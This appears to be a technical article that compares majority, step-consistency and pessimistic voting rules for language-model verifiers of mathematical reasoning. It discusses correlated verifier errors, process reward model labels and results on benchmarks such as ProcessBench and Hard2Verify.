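All these figures assume Condorcet's second condition, that different verifications make independent errors. Even if software runs 16 verifications separately, their errors will still coincide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains this by common causes. For example, jurors who never speak to each other may all have heard the same misleading witness, so an error by one makes errors by the others more likely. Repeated verifications share the same model, prompt and solution, including any persuasive but invalid step in the solution.

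Statisticians express the loss as an effective number of votes. For N independent voters, the share of correct votes has a variance of p(1 − p)/N. If the errors of every pair of voters have correlation r, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (N − 1)r. The group then has the same variance as a smaller group of independent voters:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

For N = 16 and r = 0.3, N_eff is 16/5.5, or about 3. More votes would hardly help, because N_eff cannot exceed 1/r, which is about 3.3 here. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* approximates the accuracy of correlated votes by the accuracy of N_eff independent votes.

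In the ten-step example, the approximation in that 2026 paper lowers the accuracy of each step vote from 99.6% to about 90%, so the chance that a sound solution passes all ten votes falls from 96% to about a third.

Measured correlations are often higher than 0.3. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected 52,500 judgements from seven open models, with ten samples per item at temperature 0.7. The models judged whether an answer to a reasoning question agreed with a reference answer, although one version of the prompt withheld the reference answer. On the part of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgements were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. For Qwen3-32B, the model that Rahman and colleagues use as their verifier, the correlation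 was 0.72 with the standard prompt. At that correlation, ten judgements are worth 1.34 independent ones, and adding more could never raise this above 1.39.

Zhang and Martinez also simulated what such correlations do to a majority vote of ten:

| Correlation | One judgement | Majority of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.3% | 99.6% |
| 0.25 | 86.5% | 92.7% |
| 0.50 | 86.4% | 88.5% |
| 0.75 | 86.2% | 86.7% |
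| 0.90 | 86.5% | 86.5% |

Step-by-step checking may leave more room for voting to help. Rahman and colleagues compared their synthetic labels with their own hand labels. A single verification agreed with the hand labels on 76% of steps, while step consistency over 16 verifications agreed on 89%. If errors were independent, three votes at 76% accuracy would reach 85%, five would reach 91% and 16 would reach about 99%, so the 16 verifications were about as accurate as three to five independent ones. This is a rough estimate from 788 steps and treats every step as equally hard, but it is well above the 1.4 votes that Zhang and Martinez's study implies for the same model. One possible reason is that Zhang and Martinez switched off extended reasoning where they could, which leaves less text in which samples can diverge.

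### Do different models make different mistakes?

The evidence that using several models helps is mixed. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. On the main dataset, the average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72% of the time, against a predicted 94% for independent judges with the same error rates. The best single model scored 71.8%, and on two other datasets the best model beat the panel.

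Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Choosing models from different developers hardly helped, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different developers. Asking the models to reason in writing raised the average correlation to 0.46. More elaborate ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap, except for one unstable method that did better on one dataset but worse than a plain majority vote on another.

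Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the truth, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But ambiguity can't explain all of them, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, and 2.0 on a separate test with fixed right answers.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports a much better result for mixed panels, with gains of up to 20 points on AIME competition problems over methods that use a single model. Each model on those panels solves the problem and votes for its own answer. Wrong answers can be spread over many numbers, so the right one can win with less than half the votes. Verdicts and step labels have only two possible values, so all the mistaken votes go to the same one.

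Varying what the model sees can also help a little. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) classified speakers at council meetings using three methods, each giving the same model different examples or context. Between 24% and 30% of each method's errors were unique to it. The majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 86.7% for the best single method.

### Testing whether a vote will help

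An average correlation doesn't show why voting sometimes fails. Liu treats repeated calls to a model as independent once the item is fixed, but lets the chance of success vary between items. Voting then improves accuracy on items where that chance is above one half and reduces it where the chance is below one half. Two verifiers that are each right on 80% of steps can't be told apart from a single run per step, but voting can affect them differently. If one has an 80% chance of being right on every step, voting over many runs makes it almost always right. If the other is always right on 80% of steps and always wrong on the rest, voting changes nothing.

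Two runs can. Liu proves that a vote of three is certain to beat a single call, whatever the mix of easy and hard items, exactly when

r < 1 − 1/(2p)

where p is the average accuracy and is above one half. For p = 0.8, the limit is 0.375. The same condition has a form that needs only counting. A developer runs the verifier twice on steps with known labels, and the cases where exactly one run is right must be more than twice as common as those where both are wrong. Among 1,000 steps at 80% accuracy, a correlation of 0.3 would give about 224 of the first kind and 88 of the second, which passes. A correlation of 0.7 would give 96 and 152. Voting might still help in that case, but the two runs can't guarantee it.

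Such a test could also change which verifier a developer chooses. In Liu's experiments on two language-classification tasks, one model was less accurate than another on a single call but more accurate after voting, because more of its errors varied from call to call.

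## Which voting rule has done better in tests?

Step consistency has scored slightly higher than outcome consistency, but the difference is too small to show that it is the better rule. In the most direct comparison, a labelling experiment by Rahman and colleagues, reward models trained on labels from the two rules scored within one point of each other on average. Both clearly beat models trained on single verifications.

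### The labelling experiment

In the earlier experiment with 8,000 problems, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, wrote eight solutions to each problem. Qwen3-32B, a larger and newer model from the same family, then checked each solution 16 times without seeing the correct answer. For each labelling method, the team trained a new copy of the smaller model and scored it on ProcessBench. The two voting rules therefore used the same solutions and verifier, and differed only in which verification they kept.

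There were two main baselines. One ran the verifier once per solution. The other, called reference-guided, gave the verifier the correct final answer as well. These are the F1 scores on the four problem sets, with the PRM (labels only) first and the PRM-CoT (labels with reasons) below it:

| Problem set | Single verification | Outcome consistency | Step consistency | Reference-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
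| **PRM** | | | | |
| GSM8K | 67.0 | 68.3 | 72.0 | 70.2 |
| MATH | 65.5 | 68.0 | 67.9 | 67.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 61.2 | 66.6 | 64.5 | 63.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 62.0 | 63.3 | 65.7 | 64.1 |
| Average | 63.9 | 66.6 | 67.5 | 66.4 |
| **PRM-CoT** | | | | |
| GSM8K | 62.5 | 69.5 | 67.6 | 66.1 |
| MATH | 63.0 | 68.7 | 70.3 | 66.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 56.8 | 61.4 | 63.9 | 60.2 |
| Omni-MATH | 57.0 | 60.5 | 61.0 | 59.8 |
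| Average | 59.8 | 65.0 | 65.7 | 63.2 |

Step consistency had the highest average for both kinds of model, including when compared with the two methods that used a meta-critic. It added 3.6 points over a single verification for the PRM and 5.9 for the PRM-CoT. Outcome consistency achieved most of that gain, adding 2.7 and 5.2 points respectively.

That result is much better for outcome consistency than we would expect from the ten-step example in the previous section. In that example, the verifier's errors on different steps were independent, and voting on verdicts hardly helped to locate the first error. Real errors are probably less independent. Khalifa and colleagues noticed that once their verifier had judged one step incorrect, it became more likely to mark later steps incorrect too. When a verifier does this, the step votes and the verdict vote become more alike.

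### Is the one-point lead real?

Step consistency leads by 0.9 points with the PRM and 0.7 with the PRM-CoT, but the results vary across the problem sets. On OlympiadBench, outcome consistency wins by 2.1 points with the PRM but loses by 2.5 with the PRM-CoT. On GSM8K, it loses by 3.7 with the PRM but wins by 1.9 with the PRM-CoT. It also wins by 0.1 on MATH with the PRM. If one rule produced better labels for a certain kind of problem, both kinds of model should benefit, so these reversals look like noise. Step consistency wins five of the eight comparisons, and a fair coin would come up heads at least five times in eight tosses 36% of the time.

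Rahman and colleagues give no error bars for these scores and report no repeated training runs, but the sampling error from the test set can be estimated. When accuracy on flawed solutions (a) and accuracy on sound ones (b) are about equal, the standard error of F1 is roughly

SE(F1) = ½ · √( a(1 − a)/n₁ + b(1 − b)/n₂ )

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of flawed and sound solutions. GSM8K contributes 207 flawed solutions and 193 sound ones. With both accuracies at 68%, the standard error is 2.3 points. The other three sets have 1,000 solutions each, with standard errors of 1.5 to 1.7 points. The average of all four has a standard error of about 0.9.

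A comparison between two models also depends on how often they fail on the same solutions. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the standard error of the difference is again about 0.9 points:

| Comparison | PRM | PRM-CoT |
|---|---|---|
| Step consistency over single verification | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| Outcome consistency over single verification | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| Step consistency over reference-guided | 1.1 | 2.5 |
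| Step consistency over outcome consistency | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The gains over a single verification are at least three times the standard error, so they are very unlikely to come from the choice of test cases. The difference between the two voting rules is no larger than the standard error. The benchmark would need about four times as many solutions for a lead of 0.9 points to reach twice its standard error.

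This estimate leaves out the noise that training adds. Both rules choose at random among the qualifying verifications, so a second training run with different choices would give a somewhat different model. The two favourable averages also aren't independent confirmations, because they use the same test cases and verifier.

How a verifier is prompted can matter far more than the voting rule. Khalifa and colleagues found that changing a few words in a verifier's instructions moved its F1 by up to three or four points. Changing the form of the question had a larger effect. On OlympiadBench problems, QwQ-32B-Preview scored 65.4 when asked for the first wrong step but 40.1 when asked to label every step.

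The same team found some independent support for matching on steps when they trained a small verifier with 1.5 billion parameters. They filtered the training verifications in two ways. One filter kept a verification only if all its step labels agreed with human labels, which left 65,000. The other required only that the label for the last step agree with the correctness of the final answer, which left 128,000. The verifier trained on the smaller set was clearly better at guiding another model's search for solutions. But both filters relied on known labels. A majority of the verifier's own judgements is less reliable, so matching every step could have a smaller advantage when that majority is the standard.

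### Better labels or a better student?

The ProcessBench scores are for the 14-billion-parameter models trained on the labels. Rahman and colleagues do not report how the 32-billion-parameter verifier would score if its 16 judgements were counted directly. The two scores can differ because a model trained on thousands of examples can average out some of the random mistakes in its labels, which would make a noisy labelling method look better than it is. The verifier's systematic mistakes are more likely to carry over to the trained model.

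For a more direct measure, the researchers labelled 788 steps from 75 solutions by hand, without seeing the synthetic labels. A single verification agreed with the hand labels on 76% of steps and step consistency agreed on 89%, so voting reduced the disagreements from about 189 to 87. Steps in the same solution are not independent, but even if each solution counted as one observation, the difference would still be about twice its standard error.

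This supports voting over a single check, but not step consistency over outcome consistency, because the researchers give no agreement figure for the latter. A figure for the same 788 steps would have been more informative than another point on ProcessBench.

Agreement on steps can also be misleading when errors are rare. In the human-labelled test used by Ye and colleagues, only 11.2% of steps contained an error. A judge that labelled every step correct would have been right 88.8% of the time while finding no errors, and their judge was right less often than that. The share of wrong steps in the 788 is unknown, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from finding more errors rather than raising fewer false alarms.

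A repeat of the experiment used a weaker verifier, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the same model that wrote the solutions and served as the starting point for the reward model. Training on single verifications gave an F1 of 61.8, and step consistency raised it to 65.1. This gain of 3.3 points is close to the 3.6 with the larger verifier, so voting seems to help even when the verifier is no stronger than the model being trained.

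Without this training, that 14-billion-parameter model scores 52.2 as a judge on ProcessBench. After training on single verifications from a model of its own kind, it scored 9.6 points higher, a gain almost three times the further gain from voting. Part of the 9.6 points may come from a different prompt and output format, but much of the improvement over ordinary models used as judges seems to come from the training.

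### Why did the correct answer not help more?

Models trained on reference-guided labels did worse than models trained on votes, which is surprising because the reference-guided verifier had strictly more information. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the answer anchors the verifier, so that it passes flawed steps too readily when the solution ends in the right number and marks sound steps incorrect when it ends in the wrong one. In Tim's streaming problem, a verifier given the answer of 34 dollars might find fault with the price of cable at step 1.

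The explanation is plausible, but the scores offer little support for it. If reference-guided training had taught the model to trust right answers, it should trail step consistency most on Omni-MATH, the part of ProcessBench where solutions with a correct final answer most often contain an error (more than half do). It should trail least on GSM8K, where 3.5% do. Instead, the gap was slightly smaller on Omni-MATH than on GSM8K, at 1.6 and 1.8 points for the PRM and 1.2 and 1.5 for the PRM-CoT, although differences of this size are within the noise. Counting the labels that changed when the verifier saw the answer would be a better test.

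Labels made with access to the correct answer raised the average by 2.5 points for the PRM and 3.4 for the PRM-CoT, compared with labels from a single verification without it. Sixteen votes without the answer raised it more. However, the reference-guided method appears to have used only one verification per solution, so the two methods differ in both access to the answer and number of attempts. Testing sixteen reference-guided verifications, combined by step consistency, would separate these effects. Where answers are available, that combination might well beat both methods.

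### Voting at the time of judgement

Other researchers have tested voting more directly, by running a trained judge several times on each ProcessBench solution and scoring the combined result. Zhao and colleagues averaged eight judgements of each step from GenPRM, which reasons about the step, writes Python code to check it and reads the output before giving a label. In *STEPWISER*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter judge by reinforcement learning and took a majority vote of eight judgements. They trained three versions, each using a different method to turn success rates from a given step into training labels.

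| Judge | One judgement | Eight judgements | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenPRM, 1.5 billion parameters | 57.3 | 63.4 | 6.1 |
| GenPRM, 7 billion | 75.2 | 80.5 | 5.3 |
| GenPRM, 32 billion | 77.6 | 82.6 | 5.0 |
| StepWiser, absolute success rate | 53.8 | 55.8 | 2.0 |
| StepWiser, success rate plus progress | 61.9 | 64.1 | 2.2 |
| StepWiser, ratio of success rates | 60.5 | 61.8 | 1.3 |

Xiong and colleagues suggest that their gains are modest because each judgement has only two possible values, so all wrong judgements of a step give the same label. This is true, but it can't explain why GenPRM gained more than twice as much, since its step labels are also binary.

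A more likely reason is that StepWiser's sampled judgements agree too often. In early training runs, the judge's outputs quickly became less varied, until all four sampled responses to a prompt often gave the same judgement. The team changed the training algorithm to counter this, but some of the effect may have remained. When samples nearly always agree, voting rarely changes the result. If this is the cause, developers who train a verifier by reinforcement learning should measure how much its judgements still vary before they generate 16 of them for a vote.

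With eight judgements, the 7-billion-parameter GenPRM made fewer mistakes on both flawed and sound Omni-MATH solutions. It found the first error in 70.0% of the flawed ones, up from 63.5%, and passed 85.1% of the sound ones, up from 77.4%. It also did better than the 32-billion-parameter version did with single judgements.

Voting lowered the smallest GenPRM model's F1 on GSM8K from 52.8 to 51.3. A single judgement found the first error in 37.0% of flawed solutions, while a vote among eight found it in 34.8%. The share of sound solutions that passed rose from 92.7% to 97.4%, so voting had reinforced the model's tendency to approve. Condorcet's theorem predicts that voting makes detection worse for errors the model misses more than half the time.

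However, voting can help even when accuracy is below one half. On OlympiadBench, the same small model found the first error in 47.0% of flawed solutions with one judgement and 57.2% with eight. As in the ten-step example, step voting can help when a judge fails on most whole solutions but judges most individual steps well.

These experiments compare many step judgements with one, but they don't compare step votes with verdict votes. Khalifa and colleagues tested something closer to a verdict vote. Their verifier, ThinkPRM, reads the whole solution and then gives a probability that it is correct, and they averaged this probability over several verifications. Using four verifications instead of one with the 1.5-billion-parameter version raised the accuracy of a guided search on competition problems by more than five percentage points. The test used only 100 problems, so this means about five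 more were solved. When the 14-billion-parameter version chose among finished solutions, four verifications again helped, but eight were no better than four.

The benefit of extra votes on whole solutions levels off on harder problems too. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) used between 1 and 64 judgements per solution on two sets of difficult mathematics problems, with the vote threshold set to reject no more than 5% of correct solutions. For one of the two models, 16 judgements caught 41.4% of the flawed solutions to problems from the Putnam competition, and 64 caught 39.7%. On the other set, 16 and 64 judgements both caught 35.6%. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) also reports diminishing returns from extra votes, and attributes them to errors that the judge makes consistently.

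Step votes among different models can also miss defects that the models place at different steps. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), panels of models looked for defects in a piece of reasoning, and a majority vote accepted a defect only if most of the panel blamed exactly the same step. Between 86% and 93% of the accepted defects were real, but the vote found only 38% to 63% of all defects. Panel members often noticed a problem without agreeing on where it began. Rahman and colleagues' format probably reduces the effect of such disagreements because the verifier has to label every step and tends to mark the steps after an error incorrect too. If one verification places the first error at step 3 and another places it at step 4, they then still agree from step 4 onwards.

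### Disagreement as a measure of uncertainty

A majority vote discards information about how close the vote was. Ye and colleagues tested whether that information can identify judgements that are likely to be wrong. Their measure is based on entropy, which is zero when all the judgements agree and highest when they split evenly. If p is the share of judgements that call a step incorrect,

H = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

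In the earlier example with 16 verifications of Tim's problem, the votes give these values:

| Step | Vote (correct–incorrect) | Majority label | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16–0 | correct | 0 |
| 2 | 15–1 | correct | 0.34 |
| 3 | 7–9 | incorrect | 0.99 |
| 4 and 5 | 5–11 | incorrect | 0.90 |

Step 3 is where the solver made the mistake, and it is also the label about which the verifier is least certain.

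The researchers' version, CoT Entropy, replaces the simple vote share with the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no" after writing its reasons. They tested it on 1,152 steps from 150 problems. A 72-billion-parameter model judged each step once at a low temperature, and the uncertainty score came from ten more judgements at temperature 1.

If one wrong judgement and one right judgement are picked at random, the wrong one has the higher uncertainty score 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The standard deviation over five repetitions was 1.7 percentage points, so the result is well above chance, though the score is still far from reliable. Asking the model how likely its own judgement was to be true gave only 33%, which means the model tended to be more confident when it was wrong. Counting votes without the probabilities also worked less well than the full method.

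The team then split the uncertainty into two parts. One arises because different lines of reasoning lead to different judgements. The other is the uncertainty that remains after the model has written its reasons. The first part alone predicted mistakes almost as well as the total. This is a good reason to sample several complete verifications instead of reading the probability of "yes" from one.

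A developer could use such scores to drop closely contested steps from the training data or give them less weight, though Rahman and colleagues did neither. At 68%, the filter would throw away many correct labels, mostly on difficult steps where the reward model has the most to learn. It would also keep the mistakes on which all the verifications agree.

### ProcessBench in 2026

Rahman and colleagues compare their best score, 67.5, with 61.9 for GPT-4o, 61.2 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and 56.5 for an open process reward model. All three date from 2024, and stronger judges already existed. Most of the following scores come from the comparison that Zhao and colleagues published in 2025:

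| Judge | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.9 |
| Rahman and colleagues' PRM, step consistency (14 billion parameters) | 67.5 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, eight votes | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 |
| GenPRM, 7 billion, one judgement | 75.2 |
| GenPRM, 32 billion, eight judgements | 82.6 |
| o1-mini | 87.9 |

Two of these models are half the size of Rahman and colleagues' PRM and beat it with a single judgement, although their training labels relied on known answers. OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 model that reasons at length before answering, is 20 points ahead. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that they compared their models only with judges that do not reason this way.

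Published comparisons use older models. *GPRM* (2026), from November, still lists GPT-4o and o1-mini as its proprietary judges. Current models are much stronger, so 87.9 is better read as a minimum for what a good judge can now score. This doesn't affect the comparison between the voting rules, which used the same verifier throughout. But 16 votes might not improve the labels as much if the verifier makes few random errors.

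Evidence on training without human labels or known answers is also mixed. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* reports gains of 8 points on GSM8K and 14 on OlympiadBench over a language model used directly as a judge. But in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a reward model trained on machine-made pseudo-labels scored very low on ProcessBench. The strongest model overall was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which had large-scale step supervision.

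## Should one objection be enough to reject?

For hard proofs, a single objection is often a better guide than a majority vote, because most checks miss a subtle error. The pessimistic rule rejects a solution if any check finds an error. But it also rejects a correct proof if one check is mistaken, so it suits only verifiers that rarely raise false alarms.

### The arithmetic of a subtle error

Suppose a proof contains an error that each check finds with probability c = 0.3, independently of the other checks. A majority of 15 rejects the proof only if at least eight checks find the error, which happens 5% of the time. The majority therefore misses the error 95% of the time, compared with 70% for a single check. The pessimistic rule needs only one of the N checks to find it:

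P(flawed proof rejected) = 1 − (1 − c)^N

With 15 checks, this is 99.5%. If each check has a probability f of wrongly objecting to a sound proof, the rule also rejects sound proofs:

P(sound proof rejected) = 1 − (1 − f)^N

| Checks | Majority catches the error | Pessimistic rule catches it | Pessimistic rule rejects a sound proof (f = 2%) | Same, with f = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 2% | 10% |
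| 3 | 22% | 66% | 6% | 27% |
| 5 | 16% | 83% | 10% | 41% |
| 15 | 5% | 99.5% | 26% | 79% |

If 50 of 1,000 attempts at hard problems are sound and the false-alarm rate is 2%, a majority vote of 15 verifiers passes all 50 sound proofs and about 900 flawed ones. The pessimistic rule passes 37 sound proofs and four or five flawed ones. At a 10% false-alarm rate, it passes only ten sound proofs. A mathematician who has to read whatever passes would much prefer the pessimistic rule at the 2% rate, but someone hoping for a single correct proof of an open problem might not want to risk rejecting it.

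*Odds Law* (2026) states the difference as a theorem. Each check that a proof passes multiplies the odds that it is sound by (1 − f)/(1 − c), which is 0.98/0.7 = 1.4 in this example. Fifteen passes multiply the odds by about 156, from 1 in 19 to roughly 8 to 1. If the ratio is above 1, enough passes can raise the odds to any level, even where, by Condorcet's theorem, a majority vote would make the judgement worse.

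The theorem assumes that errors are independent, but those of the nine models Kohli tested were not. If a verifier always notices the same 30% of errors in proofs, repeating the check finds nothing new. Shared mistakes also limit how many sound proofs are rejected, since 15 checks that all object to the same few reject no more than one check does.

### Repeating the check or dividing the proof

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, tested three versions of the rule:

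- The simple version checks the whole proof n times.
- The vertical version cuts the proof into chunks of at most k lines and checks each chunk once. The verifier sees the whole proof but looks for errors only in its chunk.
- The progressive version checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and drops a proof from later rounds once a check finds an error. With n rounds, it makes at most 2^n − 1 checks. A minimum chunk length stops it from cutting the proof too finely.

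Reading every line of a proof closely is a waste when the proof has an obvious error. The progressive version catches most obvious errors in the first round and reads closely only the proofs that pass it.

The team first compared the simple version of the pessimistic rule with majority voting on 300 human-graded solutions from IMO-GradingBench, which contains proof problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Adding checks steadily improved the pessimistic rule's score but hardly changed majority voting's, so the team dropped majority voting from later experiments.

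The score is the F1 of ProcessBench applied to verdicts, so the verifier doesn't have to say where the error is. The progressive version in this table makes up to seven checks on chunks of at least six lines:

| Verifier | Method | F1 | Tokens per proof, weighted by price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | One check | 78 | 3,000 |
| GPT-5-mini | Simple, 12 checks | 87 | 35,700 |
| GPT-5-mini | Progressive | 85 | 7,100 |
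| Qwen3-30B-A3B | One check | 52 | 3,100 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Simple, 12 checks | 77 | 40,700 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Progressive | 79 | 11,700 |

With GPT-5-mini, the progressive version raised F1 from 78.0 to 84.9. The share of flawed proofs it rejected rose from about 68% to 84%, while the share of sound proofs it accepted fell from 92.3% to 85.7%. It scored close to 12 full checks while using a fifth of the tokens.

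The 12-check result also shows that real checks are far from independent. One GPT-5-mini check accepts 92.3% of sound proofs. If the twelve checks were independent, they would all accept a given sound proof only 38% of the time, and F1 could not exceed about 55. The actual F1 was 87, which is possible only if the rule accepted at least 77% of sound proofs. Most of the objections to supposedly sound proofs must therefore have been to the same few proofs.

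Huang and colleagues also used the rule to improve proofs. Gemini 3 Pro wrote solutions to the six 2025 IMO problems and revised them whenever a check found an error. The unrevised solutions scored 13 out of 42 by the team's own marking. Revision with 12 whole-proof checks raised the score to 17, and the progressive version raised it to 22 with about a quarter fewer tokens. Six problems are too few for a firm comparison, and seven of the extra points came from one problem.

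### Were the false alarms really false?

Objections that recur on the same "sound" proofs could mean that those proofs aren't sound. Huang and colleagues read a sample of cases in which the progressive version had rejected a proof that the benchmark's graders had marked correct:

| Verifier | Cases read | No real error | Minor error | Critical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
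| GPT-5 | 20 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 |

The three stronger models found a real flaw in 42 of 50 cases. The researchers conclude that most of these cases were critical errors that the graders had missed. That is clearly true of Gemini 3 Pro's cases, but only half of GPT-5-mini's and slightly under half of GPT-5's were critical errors. Whether a minor error should be enough to reject a proof depends on what the proof is for.

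If GPT-5-mini's 20 cases are typical, it actually rejects between about 3% and 8% of sound proofs, depending on how one counts minor errors, rather than the 14% the benchmark suggests. But the reviewers were judging their own method, so a review by outside mathematicians would be stronger evidence.

Judging the rule by F1 alone can be misleading. Qwen3-30B-A3B's F1 rose by 27 points, the largest gain in the table of methods, yet 18 of its 20 disputed objections had no basis. A weak verifier misses so many errors that the pessimistic rule can raise its F1 a great deal even if it also rejects many good proofs for no reason.

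### Majority votes in two other tests

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, also found little benefit from majority voting, this time on step labels. Their benchmark contains 200 solutions to recent olympiad and Putnam problems, written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Annotators, most with graduate training in mathematics or a related field, spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps. A step counts as wrong if it relies on an earlier error or leaves out a case the argument needs.

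The team ran gpt-oss-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, at its lowest reasoning effort and took a majority vote on each step over 4 to 16 checks, but the F1 score for step labels barely changed. A single check at the highest reasoning effort raised it from 59.7 to 70.9. The researchers suggest that one careful reading helps more than several quick ones because each step depends on the ones before it.

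The verifiers' leniency may explain the result just as well:

| Verifier | Correct steps passed | Wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95% | 62% |
| Qwen3-32B | 92% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 10% |

Weak verifiers approve almost everything. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved an equality at a single point, then used it as though it held everywhere. The annotators marked the step wrong, but ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B passed it without mentioning the gap. At high effort, gpt-oss-20B passes 93% of correct steps. If it passes about as many at low effort, its low-effort score of 59.7 implies that it catches only about 44% of wrong ones. A majority vote would then help with the errors it usually catches but hurt with those it usually misses, and the two effects could roughly cancel.

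Pandit and colleagues also turned step labels into verdicts by rejecting any solution with a flagged step, a pessimistic rule applied across the steps of one check. Under this rule, GPT-5 rejected 94% of flawed solutions and accepted 86% of sound ones. Solutions average about nine steps, so GPT-5 would have accepted only about 58% of the sound ones if false alarms fell on steps independently. This is a second sign that false alarms cluster, although some of GPT-5's false alarms were on correct steps within flawed solutions.

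In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, a strong verifier, to check 48 proofs of two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, all written by a weaker model. GPT-5 accepted seven proofs, all of which had critical errors. Taking a majority vote over five judgements did not fix this, and neither did including a correct solution in the prompt. But when the team read sampled judgements in another experiment, they found that at least one had often caught the mistake that the majority missed.

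A different verifier may catch errors that repeated checks by one model miss. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes an automated search for a proof of an open problem. In three of 12 rounds, a GPT verifier rejected a false solution that a Gemini verifier approved. The Gemini verifier called one of these solutions "mathematically rigorous, complete". But only the Gemini verifier ever approved a solution, so the GPT verifier may have been better at finding errors, or it may have been strict enough to reject a correct proof too.

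### When objections are too easy to raise

The pessimistic rule can also reject many correct proofs. Mahdavi and colleagues had gpt-oss-120B divide each of 429 competition proofs into steps and judge the steps one at a time. A proof passed only if every step did. Compared with judging each proof as a whole, this raised the share of accepted proofs that were correct from 73.6% to 89.4%. However, the share of correct proofs it accepted fell from 78.5% to 36.4%, and overall accuracy fell from 89.1% to 85.1%.

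The progressive method of Huang and colleagues also rejects a proof on one local objection, but it rejected far fewer sound proofs. This is probably partly because it makes at most seven checks, which limits the chances to object. The researchers also instruct the verifier to pass work whose only faults are minor and easy to fix.

A verifier's prompt can change its strictness as much as the voting rule does. On another set of contest proofs, Mahdavi and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120B two different prompts and took the majority of five judgements each time. With the more lenient prompt, it accepted 99% of correct proofs, but 46% of the proofs it accepted were correct. With a prompt that required rigorous justification of every step, it accepted 45% of correct proofs, and 94% of those it accepted were correct. A developer who already uses a strict prompt may have little to gain from a strict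 voting rule.

### Checking self-contained modules

A verifier that reads one step in isolation may object because it lacks context, while one that reads a long proof can lose track of what the author has actually shown. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, try to avoid both problems by rewriting the proof before checking it:

1. A language model divides the proof into modules, such as lemmas and propositions. Each module states its premises, its conclusion and the argument between them in ordinary mathematical language.
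2. The verifier checks each module separately and assumes that the results it cites are correct.
3. Another call to the model, the calibrator, reviews the objections and maps them onto the steps of the original proof.
4. The whole process runs several times, and the final result flags a step if any run flags it.

For example, one solution to a 2024 IMO problem proved that a set S could not contain both d and −d. A later lemma used this to conclude that all nonzero members of S had the same sign, which doesn't follow, since S could contain 1 and −2. The rewrite put the earlier result next to the lemma that misused it, and the verifier flagged the gap.

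The researchers compared this method with a direct check of the whole proof. Both used GPT-5.4 mini and combined eight runs pessimistically. The researchers measured recall, the share of known errors found, and precision, the share of flags that matched a known error. On Hard2Verify, both methods had a recall of around 90%, but the modular method had higher precision and raised 28% fewer false flags per proof.

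Their second test, ArxivMathGradingBench, contains 100 research papers with 109 errors that the papers' authors later disclosed. The modular method found more errors than the direct check, but recall was only about 60% after eight runs. Precision was low for both, with several flags per paper that matched no disclosed error. The true precision may be higher, because some of those flags could be real errors that nobody has disclosed.

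A smaller test measured precision more directly, using 16 research-level proofs that expert referees had reviewed in detail. With GPT-5.5 and a single run, the modular method had 66% recall and 77% precision, compared with 54% and 76% for the direct check. Further runs raised the modular method's recall to 71%, but the referees had found only 24 errors, so the extra runs caught about one more.

Barkallah and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. When they accepted every module objection without the calibrator's review, the results were worse than those of the direct check. When they skipped the rewrite and checked each original step separately with the full solution in view, they needed six runs, or about 56 calls per solution, to find as many errors as one direct check. The advantage therefore came from the rewriting and the review of objections, not just from making more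 calls.

### Requiring two objections, or three

A developer doesn't have to choose between one objection and a majority. The following table returns to the subtle error that each check finds 30% of the time and varies how many of 15 checks must object:

| Objections needed to reject | Catches the error | Rejects a sound proof (f = 2%) | Same, with f = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pessimistic) | 99.5% | 26% | 79% |
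| 2 | 96% | 3.5% | 45% |
| 3 | 87% | 0.3% | 18% |
| 4 | 70% | 0.02% | 6% |
| 8 (majority) | 5% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

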